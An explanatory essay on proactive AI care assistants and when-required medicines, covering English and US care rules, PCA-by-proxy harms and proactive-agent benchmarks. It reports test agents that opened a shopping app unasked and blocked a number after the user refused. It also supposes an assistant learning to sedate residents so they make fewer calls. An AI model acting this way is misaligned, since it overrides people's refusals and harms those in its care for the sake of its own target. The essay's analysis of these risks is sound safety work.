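# When a care assistant should act on an inferred need without being asked

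## The choices an assistant has when nobody has asked

An AI care assistant helps look after a person at home or in a care home. It may be a robot, a talking device on a bedside table, or software that reads a building's sensors and care records. Most software waits for an instruction, but a care assistant often detects signs of a need before anyone mentions one, and its designers have to decide what it should do then. Researchers call acting without being asked proactive assistance. An inferred need is one that nobody has stated but that the assistant concludes exists from signs or records. A wrong inference about a household chore wastes some time, while a wrong inference about medicines can injure someone.

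An 84-year-old woman is out of bed at three in the morning, pacing between her bedroom and the hallway. Her doctor has prescribed paracetamol for pain and a sleeping tablet for bad nights, both to take when she needs them. She has not called out. Her hip may hurt, in which case paracetamol would help, or she may just be unable to sleep. She might also need the toilet, have mistaken the hour, or be someone who walks about at night and then goes back to bed content. A motion sensor would record much the same movement in each case.

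Care staff call medicines like hers when-required medicines, or PRN, from the Latin *pro re nata*. Staff give a blood-pressure tablet at the same hour every day however the person feels, but they give a when-required medicine only for a symptom, so someone has to judge each time whether the symptom is there. England's regulator of care services, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), lists pain, anxiety, constipation and insomnia among the usual reasons for giving one. CQC expects the care plan to describe the signs that should lead staff to offer the medicine, and to state whether the person can ask for it or needs someone to prompt them or watch for non-verbal cues.

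Staff then log what happened in the medicines administration record, or MAR. Under CQC's guidance, they enter the medicines a person takes or refuses, with the date and time. For a when-required dose, they add the reason, the amount and whether it worked. The record can therefore show things a camera can't, such as when she last had paracetamol and whether the sleeping tablet helped last week. But CQC does not require anyone to log individual doses when a person manages her own medicines, so a woman living at home could have taken a sleeping tablet at midnight without it being recorded.

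### Five responses, and a telephone

The assistant can respond in five ways, which run roughly from the least intrusive to the most.

| Response | At three in the morning | If the assistant has misread her |
|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | It stays quiet and goes on observing | A real need lasts longer |
| Ask how she is | It asks whether she is all right | It has disturbed or startled her |
| Offer help without medicine | It suggests a drink, some music or a light on the way to the toilet | She has to turn down something she did not want |
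| Offer a medicine | It tells her that paracetamol is available and lets her accept or refuse | She may accept a drug she does not need |
| Administer a medicine | It selects a dose and gives it to her | Nobody can take the dose back |

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses a coarser set of four modes: silent, ask, assist and act. It counts both kinds of offer as assisting because the person can turn them down. Care needs the finer division because accepting a sleeping tablet she did not really want may leave a woman worse off, while accepting an unwanted cup of tea would not.

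Tang and colleagues also treat silence as a choice with its own value, because the assistant can keep observing and the woman may be back in bed ten minutes later. They don't put their modes in a fixed order, and the ranking in the table has exceptions too. For example, a loud voice from a dark corner could frighten a confused woman more than a lamp that comes on quietly.

Calling a human isn't ranked with the other choices because the assistant can do it at any point, whether while watching, after the woman fails to answer, or instead of offering a tablet. But a call can wake a daughter or take a night carer away from somebody else, and it lets another person know how the woman is spending her night. UC Davis' *What AI can do for older adults*, an article from about 2023, describes a system built around this choice, which researchers were then testing in an apartment-like laboratory. Sensors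 pick up vibrations in each room, and software looks for events such as a fall or an unusual number of trips to the bathroom and sends the information to a relative or caregiver. Frequent trips at night may point to a urinary infection, which neither of the woman's two medicines treats and which a person who comes to look is more likely to discover.

### Two opposite errors

The assistant can fail the person in its care by doing too much or too little. A false intervention is an unrequested action that the person did not need or that nobody had permitted. A missed need is a real need that the assistant stayed silent about.

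The same two errors occur in software unrelated to care. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that operate mobile phones, calls them unwarranted intervention and false passivity. In one case, an agent working for a simulated grandmother failed to start her morning weather routine, although the trigger for it had occurred. Another agent invented a wish to go shopping and opened a shopping app without asking. A third asked about a message from an unfamiliar number, received a clear refusal, and blocked the number anyway. Blocking a number after a refusal is an irritation, but giving someone medication after a refusal would be a serious incident.

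An assistant can also be right that something is wrong but choose the wrong remedy. *HALO* (2026), another test of proactive agents, starts from the premise that observations can signal a need without establishing what would meet it or whether the agent may act. Suppose the woman is pacing because her hip hurts, and the assistant gives her the sleeping tablet. It has made both errors at once, because she has taken a sedative she did not need and is still in pain.

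A person may also need help but be unwilling to accept it. *PRISM* (2026), a method for deciding when an agent should speak, estimates separately whether the user needs help and whether she would accept it, and weighs the harm of false alarms against the harm of misses. The woman might well benefit from paracetamol and still not want a machine talking to her at that hour.

An assistant could avoid nearly all false interventions by doing nothing until someone asks. This works tolerably well for people who can speak up, though some would rather lie awake than bother anyone, but it fails people who can't. A woman with advanced dementia may not connect the ache in her hip with a tablet in a cupboard, and a woman who has had a stroke may not find the words to ask. If the assistant waited for a request, either woman would go without the paracetamol her doctor prescribed for this kind of pain. Staff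 might not notice, because the administration record doesn't show offers that nobody made. CQC tells care homes not to limit offers of when-required medicines to the regular medicines rounds, which also counts against waiting for requests. *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) cites studies of domestic work that support the same conclusion, in which the ideal helper sees what needs doing and does it without being asked.

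People who cannot ask for help often cannot easily refuse it either, or report the next morning that a tablet made them dizzy. The arguments for speaking first and for being careful with medicine are therefore both strongest for these people.

### Reminders and decisions

Tang and colleagues count a decision as proactive only if the system introduces something that no instruction or preset rule had already fixed, such as the moment or the goal. The system must also choose that action over real alternatives, including silence, based on what it believes about the person and the consequences. A device that announces at eight every evening that it is time for a heart tablet does not meet this definition, even though it speaks first, because a prescriber and whoever programmed the device had already made the decision.

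Sensors make the distinction between a reminder and a decision a little less clear. ElliQ, a tabletop companion from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, greeted one user in New York each morning when she switched on the light, according to the UC Davis article. If a rule written in advance fully determines that greeting, it is closer to a reminder. A device that detected the same light at three in the morning, estimated whether she was ill or only thirsty, and weighed speaking against leaving her alone would be making a decision. When-required medicines always call for this kind of decision, because nobody knows in advance which nights will be painful.

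Patel and Chernova grade robots by how much information they have to do without:

- **Level 0, reactive assistance.** The robot knows the person's goal and how she will go about reaching it. This happens mostly in rigid settings such as factories.
- **Level 1, collaborative assistance.** The robot knows the goal but has to work out her next moves. A carer who told the assistant to help the woman back to bed would put it here.
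- **Level 2, unprompted assistance.** Nobody has given the robot a goal, and it must infer one from the present situation and from past behaviour.

The case of the woman in the hallway is a level 2 problem. At this level, Patel and Chernova judge a robot by comparing what happens with what would have happened without it, counting both the goals the person achieves and the effort she spends. A wrong guess counts against the robot when she has to undo or redo something. They found that earlier methods, which had done well against fixed records of human behaviour, did far worse once a language model played the resident and adapted to the robot. Some made more work than they saved. Other systems tested only on recordings may also do worse in use. Effort is a sensible measure for a cup put in the wrong cupboard, but a poor one for a swallowed tablet, because she cannot undo swallowing it.

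### What exists in late 2026

Companion devices already start conversations. In *Negotiating independence* (Oitzman and Demaitre, 2026), Intuition Robotics' chief executive puts contacts between ElliQ and its user at 45 a day, while the UC Davis article puts them at about 20. ElliQ follows changes in sleep, mood and activity and can alert relatives or clinicians. It does not diagnose, a separate layer of software intercepts medical advice, and the user has to agree to any health goal. The University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB, 2026) is recruiting older adults to try it for reminders and wellness check-ins.

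Robots that move about the home are rarer. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes Stretch, a wheeled robot that a University of New Hampshire laboratory is piloting with a 59-year-old man who has a brain injury and dementia. Several times a day, it rolls into the living room, asks him a yes-or-no question, such as whether he wants to exercise, and prompts him to eat lunch, drink water and take his medication. The article calls home robots that are both helpful and lifelike "mostly a pipe dream".

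The HiDO HomeCare System, a medication dispenser, reads the dose and schedule from a chip in the bottle cap, checks the person's face, releases the medicine, films the person taking it and can alert a caregiver. *A Comprehensive Self-Medication Management System to Reduce Medication Errors* (Basapur, 2026) reports a trial with 35 pairs of a caregiver and a person with mild cognitive impairment or early dementia. Every pair completed at least one dispensing, and the first attempt took 1 minute 41 seconds on average. The trial took place in a clinic, after a live demonstration, with vitamin C that nobody swallowed, and the manufacturer helped to run it. This is evidence that people can operate the machine, but not that it improves their health. A UC Davis trial listing invites people aged 65 and over with dementia to test whether the HiDO-ALZ device improves their adherence and health. UC Davis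 Health's *Clinical trial tests AI-assisted medication device for older adults with memory loss* (2026) also concerns help with keeping to a medication regimen. A dispenser of this type checks that the right person gets the right tablet at the scheduled hour, but it does not have to judge whether the user needs one that night.

One research robot comes closer to adjusting its help to the person. In *Assist-As-Needed*, Gangaraju, Inaparthy and colleagues (2025) programmed Pepper, a humanoid robot, to help people with dementia take their medicines. Pepper starts with a spoken reminder, adds gestures if that isn't enough, and at the highest level leads the person to the bottle and talks them through each step. The idea comes from occupational therapy, where practitioners give the least help that works so that people keep doing what they still can.

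The team tested the robot on twelve healthy adults in a university laboratory. Each searched a cluttered room for an emptied pill bottle and opened the cap, once with only spoken hints on request and once with the robot leading the way. They took an average of 91.8 seconds to find the bottle with hints and 29.7 seconds with guidance. Perceived workload was low both times, at about 20 out of 100 with hints and 14 with guidance. The guided search appears to have come second, so practice may explain some of the gain. The study also compared two fixed levels of help, so it doesn't show whether the robot can pick the right level for a given person.

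For the woman in the hallway, it matters more that the robot did not start anything by itself. Participants pressed one button to set it moving and another to talk to it, and the recording controls confused some of these healthy adults. An eye tracker captured moments when someone looked at the bottle without acting, a possible sign of confusion, but Gangaraju and colleagues had not yet connected those data to the robot's behaviour, so it could not yet use them to infer a need.

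Outside care, agents that act unprompted have become a consumer product. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from 2 December 2026, OpenAI extends its personal assistants, called dots, to ordinary paying subscribers worldwide and promises that they "find ways to help before you ask". In one example, a dot notices that a recently bought television is now $300 cheaper and checks the shop's price-match policy. It starts a refund request, the step that has consequences, only after the user approves, which makes this close to level 2 assistance.

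### Medicine on a machine's own inference

Published accounts up to December 2026 describe no care assistant in use that chooses and gives a when-required tablet because it has inferred a need. The main exception to the wider pattern is the automated insulin system used in diabetes care, which joins a glucose sensor, a pump and a control program. The program commonly adjusts delivery every five minutes, predicts glucose 30 to 60 minutes ahead, and gives correction doses automatically (Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues, 2026, *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*).

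Automated insulin delivery works well in selected older people. In a randomised trial with 82 participants aged 65 to 86, it cut the share of time they spent with low glucose from 2.57% to 1.58%. A pooled analysis of five trials in older adults found 84% lower odds of severe low-glucose episodes. Galeano and colleagues caution that studies have often under-represented or excluded frail people, and that cognitive impairment can interfere with using the system. A care-home assistant would mostly meet people who are frail or cognitively impaired.

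The pump also has advantages that the assistant in the hallway lacks. Its sensor measures glucose, which is what insulin changes. The doses are small, and the program can hold back the next one if glucose starts to fall. Wearers are screened and trained before they start, and in every current system but one, somebody still has to enter the carbohydrate in each meal. Pain has no comparable sensor, and a tablet is a single dose that can't be stopped partway. An assistant that gave the woman one of her two medicines because she was pacing would also have to decide what was wrong with her, which no insulin pump has to do.

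## Settling what the assistant may do with medicines

Someone has to decide what the assistant may do with the tablets of the woman in the hallway before anyone can calculate how sure it must be to mention one to her. Care homes have had to settle the same question for their human staff, and their rules are a useful starting point because they cover care workers as well as nurses.

In England, CQC describes support that ranges from reminding a person to take a medicine, through opening the packet and popping out the tablets, to administering the medicine. *Managing medicines in care homes* (2014), a guideline from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), defines administration more broadly, as checking and giving a medicine or helping to give it. Under that definition, a robot arm that only pressed a tablet out of its foil would arguably be administering the medicine.

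Help with when-required medicines can also mean offering a dose. A reminder assumes that a dose is due, whereas a person who is offered one may well be right to decline it.

| Kind of help | What happens | Who does it in an English care home |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Someone reminds her that a dose is due | Care staff, and the home keeps a record of the reminder |
| Offering | Someone tells her a when-required medicine is available, and she accepts or refuses | Care staff, following her care plan |
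| Assisting | Someone opens the packet or presses out the tablet | Staff trained in medicines, if this counts as helping to give |
| Administering | Someone checks the medicine, selects the dose and gives it | Designated staff whom the home has trained and assessed as competent |

NICE does not reserve any of these tasks for nurses, but a home must not let anyone administer medicines if they have finished the training without acquiring the skills. NICE also tells staff to assume that a resident can look after her own medicines unless a risk assessment indicates otherwise. If the woman keeps her paracetamol in a locked drawer in her room, she can accept the assistant's offer and take the tablets herself. If staff hold it, a carer has to bring it, so an offer at three in the morning also commits a carer's time.

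### A care plan that software can check

The instructions for making an offer belong in the care plan. For each when-required medicine, CQC wants the plan to state the condition it treats, the dose, the most the person may take in a day and the shortest gap between doses. The plan should also cover the signs of need, whether the person can ask, what to try before medicine, when to review the prescription and when to consult the prescriber. If two medicines treat the same condition, it should state the order in which to give them. NICE also asks for the effect the medicine should have.

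If the woman in the hallway lives in an English care home, her plan might look like this. The doses and times are examples, and her prescriber would set the real ones.

| Item | Paracetamol | Sleeping tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Arthritis pain in the right hip | Short-term insomnia |
| Dose | Two 500 mg tablets | One tablet |
| Limits | At least 6 hours apart, and at most 3 doses in any 24 hours | At most one in any 24 hours |
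| Signs of need | She says the hip hurts, limps, or holds it when she stands up | She says she cannot sleep and is upset about it; being out of bed is not enough |
| Can she ask? | Usually by day; at night she rarely asks but answers a direct question | Yes |
| Try first | A change of position, a warm pack | The toilet, a drink, company, and a check for pain |
| Expected effect | Walks more easily within an hour | Asleep within an hour |
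| Review | After 4 weeks, or sooner if she takes it every day | After 14 days |
| Consult the prescriber | Two doses in a row have not helped | She is drowsy or unsteady the next morning |
| What the assistant may do | Offer it, then call the carer to give it | Pass on a request to the carer, but not raise the subject |

The last row, which CQC does not ask for, contains the assistant's standing permission. This is a recorded authorisation, given in advance, for a named action under named conditions, and it can be withdrawn. If the row is blank, the assistant has no permission.

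Software can check the limits by arithmetic, but their wording matters. Suppose the administration record shows that she took paracetamol at 08:10, 14:10 and 20:15 the day before. At 03:00, the last dose was six and three-quarter hours ago, which is a long enough gap. But she has had three doses in the past 24 hours, so she cannot have another before 08:10. A program that restarted its count at midnight would find no doses for the new day and offer her a fourth in under 19 hours. CQC and NICE both refer to the maximum amount in a day, which a programmer could interpret either way, so the plan above specifies "any 24 hours". The assistant should not offer paracetamol at 03:00. It could suggest the warm pack, and it should tell the carer that three doses have apparently not controlled the pain.

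The arithmetic also depends on a complete record. NICE tells staff to make the entry only once the resident has taken the medicine, and as soon as possible afterwards, so a dose that a carer gave at 02:50 might still be missing from the record ten minutes later. A resident might also get the same drug from two sources. NICE warns homes not to give paracetamol as a homely remedy, meaning a non-prescription product for a minor ailment, to a resident who already receives it on prescription. When someone moves into a home, NICE asks for the date and time of their last when-required dose. If an assistant finds no entry for a new resident, it should treat the last dose as unknown and ask a carer, because she may have taken a dose that isn't in the record.

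The signs of need are harder to turn into a check. NICE's example of a good instruction is "when low back pain is troublesome take 1 tablet". A person can judge that about her own pain, but a machine has to rely on signs it can observe. Even a limp or a wince leaves room for doubt, which is why nurses use pain scales.

### Consent, refusal and capacity

An offer only makes sense if the person can refuse it. Under NICE guidance, the prescriber or care staff record the resident's informed consent to a course of treatment once, and need not record it again each time she takes the medicine. But she can refuse any individual dose. NICE includes the resident's right to refuse among its six "rights" of administration, along with the right resident, medicine, route, dose and time.

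A standing permission can work in the same way. The woman might agree one afternoon, with her daughter present, that the assistant may ask about her hip at night. That would not mean she had agreed to take paracetamol at three the next morning. If she refuses it, staff should record the circumstances and any reason she gives, unless they already have an agreed plan for refusals. If she keeps refusing, they should tell the prescriber, with her agreement. An assistant that receives a refusal would have to enter it in her care record and administration record, where staff look for it, and not only in its own log.

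Capacity, which in the law of England and Wales means the ability to make a particular decision at the time it has to be made, complicates this. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a choice. NICE says prescribers must assume a resident has capacity and assess it if they have concerns. It adds that capacity can fluctuate and that how often they review it should depend on the cause.

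The woman may therefore be able to decide about paracetamol at lunch but not when she is half awake and confused. A yes-or-no database field for capacity would not settle the matter. An assistant cannot carry out a capacity assessment, but it can notice that she answered a question about her hip by asking when her late husband's train gets in. It should then fetch a carer and not treat a stray "yes" as acceptance.

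If she lacks capacity for the decision, other people have to decide in her best interests. NICE expects them to find out her past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, involve her as far as possible, talk to people who know her well, and limit any restrictions on her care. The Act also requires them to consider whether she is likely to regain capacity, which favours waiting until breakfast if the decision can wait. For a woman with advanced dementia, this discussion has to take place beforehand, because nobody can hold it in a hallway at three in the morning. It should end in a specific decision, for example that a carer will give her paracetamol when she guards her hip and cries out on standing. The assistant can then watch for those signs and call the carer, but it has no authority to extend the decision to other signs or medicines.

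The guidance calls hiding medicine in food or drink "covert administration". NICE rules it out for a resident who has capacity to decide about her treatment. For one who lacks capacity, the process includes an assessment and a meeting of care staff, the prescriber, a pharmacist and a relative or advocate. They record their reasons and a plan for giving the medicine, and they regularly review whether it is still necessary. A robot that stirred a crushed tablet into her bedtime drink because she had twice refused it would bypass all of this. A robot that handed her a tablet and said "here is something to make you comfortable" would come close to doing the same. The simplest safeguard is for the assistant to name the medicine and its purpose whenever it offers one.

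Doing nothing is not automatically safe under the rules either. NICE lists deliberately withholding a medicine without a valid reason as a possible safeguarding issue (abuse or neglect), along with using a medicine for reasons other than the resident's benefit. A home that switched off all offers at night to spare its staff could raise such an issue.

### American limits on when-required sedatives

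US federal rules for nursing homes are stricter about the woman's second medicine than about her first. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines a psychotropic drug as one that affects brain activity associated with mental processes and behaviour, and includes hypnotics, which people take to fall asleep or stay asleep. A nursing home may give a resident a psychotropic drug on a when-required order only to treat a specific diagnosed condition documented in the clinical record, and the order lasts no more than 14 days.

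A doctor or other prescriber who wants a longer order should document the reason and state how long it will run. The limit is tighter for antipsychotics, because the order can't be renewed unless the prescriber evaluates the resident for that medicine. The section was last amended in May 2024 and could change again. Gayed (2026), in *CMS Wants to Stop Making Nursing Home Buyers Tear Out Old Rooms*, reported that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees these homes, proposed in November 2026 to cut rules across all 21 types of provider it pays. Anyone writing the 14-day limit into software would need to keep it up to date.

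Under this limit, if the woman's sleeping tablet was ordered for 14 days and the prescriber has not extended the order, the care assistant cannot offer it on the fifteenth night, however well it worked the night before. The limit does not apply to paracetamol, but the general ban on unnecessary drugs does. That ban covers any drug given without adequate indications for its use, for too long or without adequate monitoring. A tablet given for pacing, when nobody knew why she was pacing, would be hard to defend under the ban.

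Inspectors also look at motive. In 2025, CMS moved its guidance on unnecessary psychotropics into the rule on chemical restraints, which covers drugs used to control residents rather than treat them. Washington DSHS's *Revised Long-Term Care (LTC) Surveyor Guidance* (2025), which summarises the changes for that state's inspectors, reports that the meaning of "convenience" was widened to include medicines that cause sedation or reduce the work staff do to meet residents' needs. Suppose designers told a care assistant to minimise calls to the night carer, and it learned that residents who take a sleeping tablet generate fewer calls. If it acted on this, it would be sedating people for convenience, even if nobody at the home had intended it.

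The guidance also stresses the resident's consent. Justice in Aging, an American legal advocacy group, quotes its requirement that staff tell the resident, her family or her representative about the benefits, risks and alternatives before they start or increase a medicine. The resident may then accept or decline. *PRN Psychotropic Medications for Behaviors*, from AAPACN, an association of nurses in long-term care, reproduces an example of the most serious level of breach. In that case, staff kept giving a when-required antipsychotic, prescribed for acute delirium, every day beyond 14 days without a re-evaluation. An automated system could easily repeat that failure if it treated an old order as permanent.

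English guidance is similar but sets no fixed number of days. CQC tells staff to try to relieve distress or agitation in a way that suits the person before deciding to use a medicine, and asks that when-required prescriptions for this purpose last as short a time as possible. The home may have to report overuse of medicines to control behaviour as a safeguarding incident.

### What a request protects against

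Hospitals have a well-documented example of what can go wrong when someone other than the patient decides that a dose is due. In patient-controlled analgesia (PCA), the patient presses a button and a pump delivers a small dose of pain medicine, often morphine, into a vein. The pump enforces a minimum time between doses and a maximum amount over a set period. A further safeguard is that a sedated patient does not press the button. Michael Cohen, then president of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, explained to Drug Topics that each dose is smaller than the amount needed for sedation, so an oversedated patient stops pressing the button before taking more.

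PCA by proxy means that a relative, nurse or other person presses the button for the patient. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *PCA by Proxy* (2005) describes several cases from reporting systems. In one, a specialist walked in on a patient's boyfriend pressing the button. The patient's blood oxygen saturation had fallen to 40%, and staff stopped the pump and gave her pure oxygen. In another, a man in severe pain replied "What button?" when staff asked whether he had been using his. A nurse had been pressing it for him all night.

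The worst case involved a 72-year-old woman recovering from cancer surgery. Her prescription permitted a starting dose of 2 mg of morphine and then 1 mg every ten minutes, up to 6 mg an hour. She was restless and agitated in the recovery unit, and after surgery she remained barely responsive and could not say whether she was in pain. Nurses often pressed the button for her over the next 48 hours. They recorded her vital signs but did not recognize her seriously low blood pressure and very shallow breathing as signs of morphine poisoning. Her heart and breathing stopped, she suffered brain damage from lack of oxygen, and she died months later without regaining consciousness.

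The pump's limits did not save her, because at 6 mg an hour they would have allowed up to 288 mg over those two days. Whoever set them could reasonably have assumed that the patient would ask for far less than the maximum, but this no longer held once other people were pressing the button.

It is unclear how often this happens, although the mechanism is the same however rare it is. The available counts come from reports that somebody chose to file, so they can't give a rate. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority cites 15 reports of PCA errors by proxy in the databases of the U.S. Pharmacopeia, a standards body for medicines. Family members accounted for 12, nurses for two and a pharmacist for one, but the small number of nurses may only mean that colleagues didn't see a nurse pressing the button as an error. *JCAHO alert gives new recommendations for PCA* (2005) reports that the Joint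 Commission, which accredits American hospitals, had only one medication error of this kind in its own database, while U.S. Pharmacopeia had received 6,069 reports of PCA errors of all kinds. *Patient-controlled pain med can increase risk of errors* (2009) describes a later study of more than 9,500 PCA errors over five years, in which 6.5% harmed the patient, compared with 1.5% of medication errors in general. That study also covered all PCA errors, including wrongly programmed pumps. PSNet's *Patient controlled analgesia by proxy* (2016) notes that the Joint Commission retired its 2004 alert on the subject in 2016.

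An assistant that gave the woman in the hallway a tablet because she was pacing would be doing the equivalent of pressing a patient's PCA button for her. If she had asked for the tablet, her request would have shown that she was alert enough to speak, that something was bothering her, and probably what it was. It would also have been evidence that she wanted the medicine. Without a request, the assistant has to learn all of this some other way. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority warns hospitals that PCA is for pain, "not agitation or restlessness", and restlessness is most of what a motion sensor can detect.

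The protection is strongest for medicines that sedate, because the effect that makes another dose dangerous also makes the patient less likely to ask for one. Too much paracetamol injures the liver without making a person sleepy, so someone in pain could keep asking for it, and the assistant has to count doses to protect her. A request for a second sleeping tablet is also weaker evidence that another dose is safe than a press of the pain button, because the first tablet may not have taken effect yet, or a forgetful patient may not remember taking it. The assistant should check the dose limits whether or not the patient asks.

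Not everybody can make a request. A nurse quoted in Relias Media's *Avoid PCA errors with education* points out that if staff give a PCA pump to an older person with cognitive impairment, they are relying on PCA by proxy, with the errors that it brings. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority accepts that nurses may control the pump in critical care, provided that the hospital has rules for selecting patients and tools for assessing pain and sedation. It also recommends closer monitoring, such as continuous measurement of blood oxygen. The hospital has to replace the protection lost when the patient doesn't control the pump. A care assistant that acts for someone who cannot ask needs a comparable safeguard, and the obvious one is a carer who comes to check on the person.

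An accepted offer gives the assistant some of the information that a request would. If the woman is offered paracetamol, says that her hip hurts and accepts, she has shown that she is awake and has named a symptom. She has not shown that the pain was bad enough for her to ask, because some people accept whatever they are offered. That uncertainty is a modest problem for paracetamol within its limits but a larger one for a sleeping tablet, which is why the plan above lets the assistant pass on her request for the tablet but not suggest it.

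### Titles, licences and tasks

American states have begun to legislate about machines in nursing, mostly to control what a machine may call itself. Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 2748* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars any nonhuman entity, including an AI agent, from using eight titles, including registered nurse, certified nursing assistant and certified medication aide. Medication aides give medicines, and in Oregon they hold a certificate where nurses hold a licence, according to a summary by the Oregon Legislative Assembly. The law covers only titles, so it does not address whether a robot may hand someone a tablet.

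Other states have gone further:

- **Washington.** Only a "human person" with a licence may practise as a registered nurse, nurse practitioner or licensed practical nurse, according to Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 2155* (2026). The bill passed by 87 votes to 8 in the House and 46 to 2 in the Senate, and ACR, the American College of Radiology, gives 11 June 2026 as the date it took effect.
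- **Delaware.** Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 191* (2026), approved on 23 April, prohibits licensing a nonhuman entity as a nurse or physician assistant or certifying one to practise medicine. It also restricts their titles.
- **California.** Since January 2026, the state can act against developers or users of an AI system that implies it holds a healthcare licence, ACR reports.
- **Illinois.** Illinois General Assembly's *HB4804* (2026) would go beyond titles and prohibit substituting AI for nursing services, but its last recorded action was referral to a committee in February.

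None of these measures authorises a machine to administer medicines, but they don't amount to a general ban either. The sponsor of Delaware's bill told the Cape Gazette (*Healthcare AI bill passes unanimously in the House*, 2026) that it "does not ban AI in healthcare" but ensures that patients know who is providing their care and who is accountable. Utah has piloted AI prescribing, but renewing a prescription is different from giving someone a dose.

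The federal nursing-home rules in the eCFR come closest to answering this question. They allow unlicensed personnel to administer drugs if state law permits it, but only under the general supervision of a licensed nurse. They also require homes to keep medicines locked up, give keys only to authorised personnel, and normally have a licensed nurse in charge of every shift. "Personnel" most naturally means people, so a company that relied on that word to let its robot give out sleeping tablets would be taking a considerable legal risk.

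Insulin pumps and patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) pumps lawfully deliver medicines as medical devices, without holding a nursing role. A clinician prescribes the treatment and sets or approves its limits, and the device operates within them. This seems the more plausible route for a care assistant to administer when-required medicines one day. The assistant's makers would have to show a regulator that it can recognise pain reliably without a direct measurement like the one a glucose sensor provides.

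A more basic objection to borrowing rules written for people is that they depend on someone being able to answer for a mistake. In Washington State Legislature hearings, supporters of the title law argued that AI cannot be held accountable when something goes wrong, and that nursing needs ethical judgement which nobody can safely automate. A nurse knows she can lose her licence and her livelihood if she gives the wrong sedative, whereas a robot has nothing comparable to lose. NICE expects personal accountability even for the mildest medicines. Staff who give homely remedies should be named in the home's written process, and they sign it to confirm that they have the skills and will answer for their actions.

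Defenders of the assistant can reply that people without licences are already delegated this kind of care. Care workers in English homes give medicines every day, and American homes can use medication aides. These workers follow a plan that somebody more qualified wrote, as the assistant would, and software may well keep a more reliable record of details such as the third dose being given at 20:15.

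The reply is right that a licence is not essential, and that point is enough to justify letting an assistant offer medicines under a plan like the one above. It does not carry over easily to administering them. An unlicensed carer has passed an assessment, works under supervision and can be held personally accountable. The plan also relies on her ability to notice signs it does not mention. If the woman is slurring her words or has a fresh bruise on her forehead, the carer will notice and put the tablets back. Until an assistant can do that dependably, a person should give the medicine.

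Someone must also be responsible for the assistant's offers, most naturally a named member of staff who approves its row in each care plan and can withdraw it. NICE asks homes to review every care worker's competence with medicines once a year, and perhaps more often after an incident. Software can change overnight, so an update that altered how the assistant recognises pain would call for a new assessment before it made another offer, much as a new carer would need one before her first medicines round.

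## Recognising a need nobody has stated

A carer who finds the woman in the hallway at three in the morning will usually try to work out why she is up before deciding what to do. The assistant has to do the same with less information. The woman's care plan lists the signs that should lead to an offer of paracetamol, but pacing can have many causes, and what helps with one may not help with another.

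| Possible cause | What else might point to it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | She limps, holds her hip or winces as she stands | A warm pack, or paracetamol if the limits allow it |
| Full bladder | She heads for the bathroom or pulls at her nightclothes | A light and a clear way to the toilet |
| Fear or disorientation | She calls for someone, tries the doors or gets dressed | Company and a calm voice |
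| Delirium | She became confused over hours or days, and it comes and goes | A carer at once, and a clinician to look for the illness behind it |
| Effect of a medicine | She became restless after a new drug or a change of dose | A carer, and a prescriber to review the medicine |
| Ordinary wakefulness | She is calm, and this is how she spends many nights | Nothing |

Two of these causes can make medicine the wrong response. Delirium is a sudden disturbance of attention and thinking that an infection, an operation or a drug can cause, and a sedative may worsen it. Some antipsychotics cause a restlessness that makes it hard to sit still, so staff who mistook it for agitation and gave more of the drug would make it worse. The causes also overlap, since a urinary infection can send her to the bathroom and make her delirious on the same night.

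The assistant can narrow the list without disturbing her, although it can't find out this way whether her hip hurts. It can check the administration record for a medicine started this week, compare tonight with her last thirty nights, and see whether she has already been to the toilet and come back.

### Pain that nobody treats

Pain deserves particular attention because staff often miss it. According to *Testing the Implementation of the PAIN-CPG-EIT* (Resnick, Galik and colleagues, 2026), pain affects 30% to 80% of nursing-home residents with dementia, and many are not assessed or treated for it. In *Cognitive status and use of analgesics and anxiolytics*, a study of Czech nursing homes, 68% of the 205 residents identified as being in pain were receiving no pain medicine. Among those with moderate to severe cognitive impairment, the figure was 87%.

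Those figures cover all pain relief. The evidence on when-required doses is more limited, but most of it agrees with them. In *Pro re nata prescribing and administration for neuropsychiatric symptoms and pain*, Griffiths, Surr and colleagues (2019) studied 728 people with dementia or memory problems in 50 British care homes and counted only 317 when-required prescriptions for pain or behavioural symptoms. The review *Practical Considerations of PRN Medicines Management* reports that staff gave even fewer of these medicines than doctors prescribed. It also describes six Australian care services in which 94% of residents had a when-required medicine on their chart but only 28% received one during the study. *A descriptive study of pain treatment and its follow-up in primary care* reports that, after orthopaedic care, doctors prescribed when-required opioids to 2 of 15 patients with dementia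 and 19 of 34 without it.

Low use does not prove neglect. A resident who takes paracetamol at fixed times may not need extra doses, and the orthopaedic study was very small. There is also contrary evidence from *Medication administration in aged care facilities*, a systematic review which found that residents with a dementia diagnosis were more likely to receive when-required medicines. The review suggests that staff may feel more comfortable making the decision for these residents. But the finding covers every kind of when-required medicine, including sedatives, so these residents may still receive too little pain relief. The Czech study is the most direct evidence because its researchers established who was in pain before checking what those residents received.

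### Treating pain to reduce agitation

If untreated pain causes some of the agitation seen in dementia, treating the pain should make people calmer. Husebo, Ballard and colleagues tested this in *Efficacy of treating pain to reduce behavioural disturbances* (2011), a trial of 352 residents with moderate to severe dementia and significant agitation in 18 nursing homes in western Norway. They randomised 60 whole units, because staff trained in treating pain could hardly use that training with only some residents. For eight weeks, 175 residents received pain treatment under a stepwise protocol and 177 received their usual care.

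About two-thirds of residents in the treatment group were on the first step, paracetamol at up to 3 g a day. Residents who were already taking pain relief or couldn't swallow tablets could go on to low-dose morphine, a patch containing the opioid buprenorphine, or pregabalin, a drug for nerve pain.

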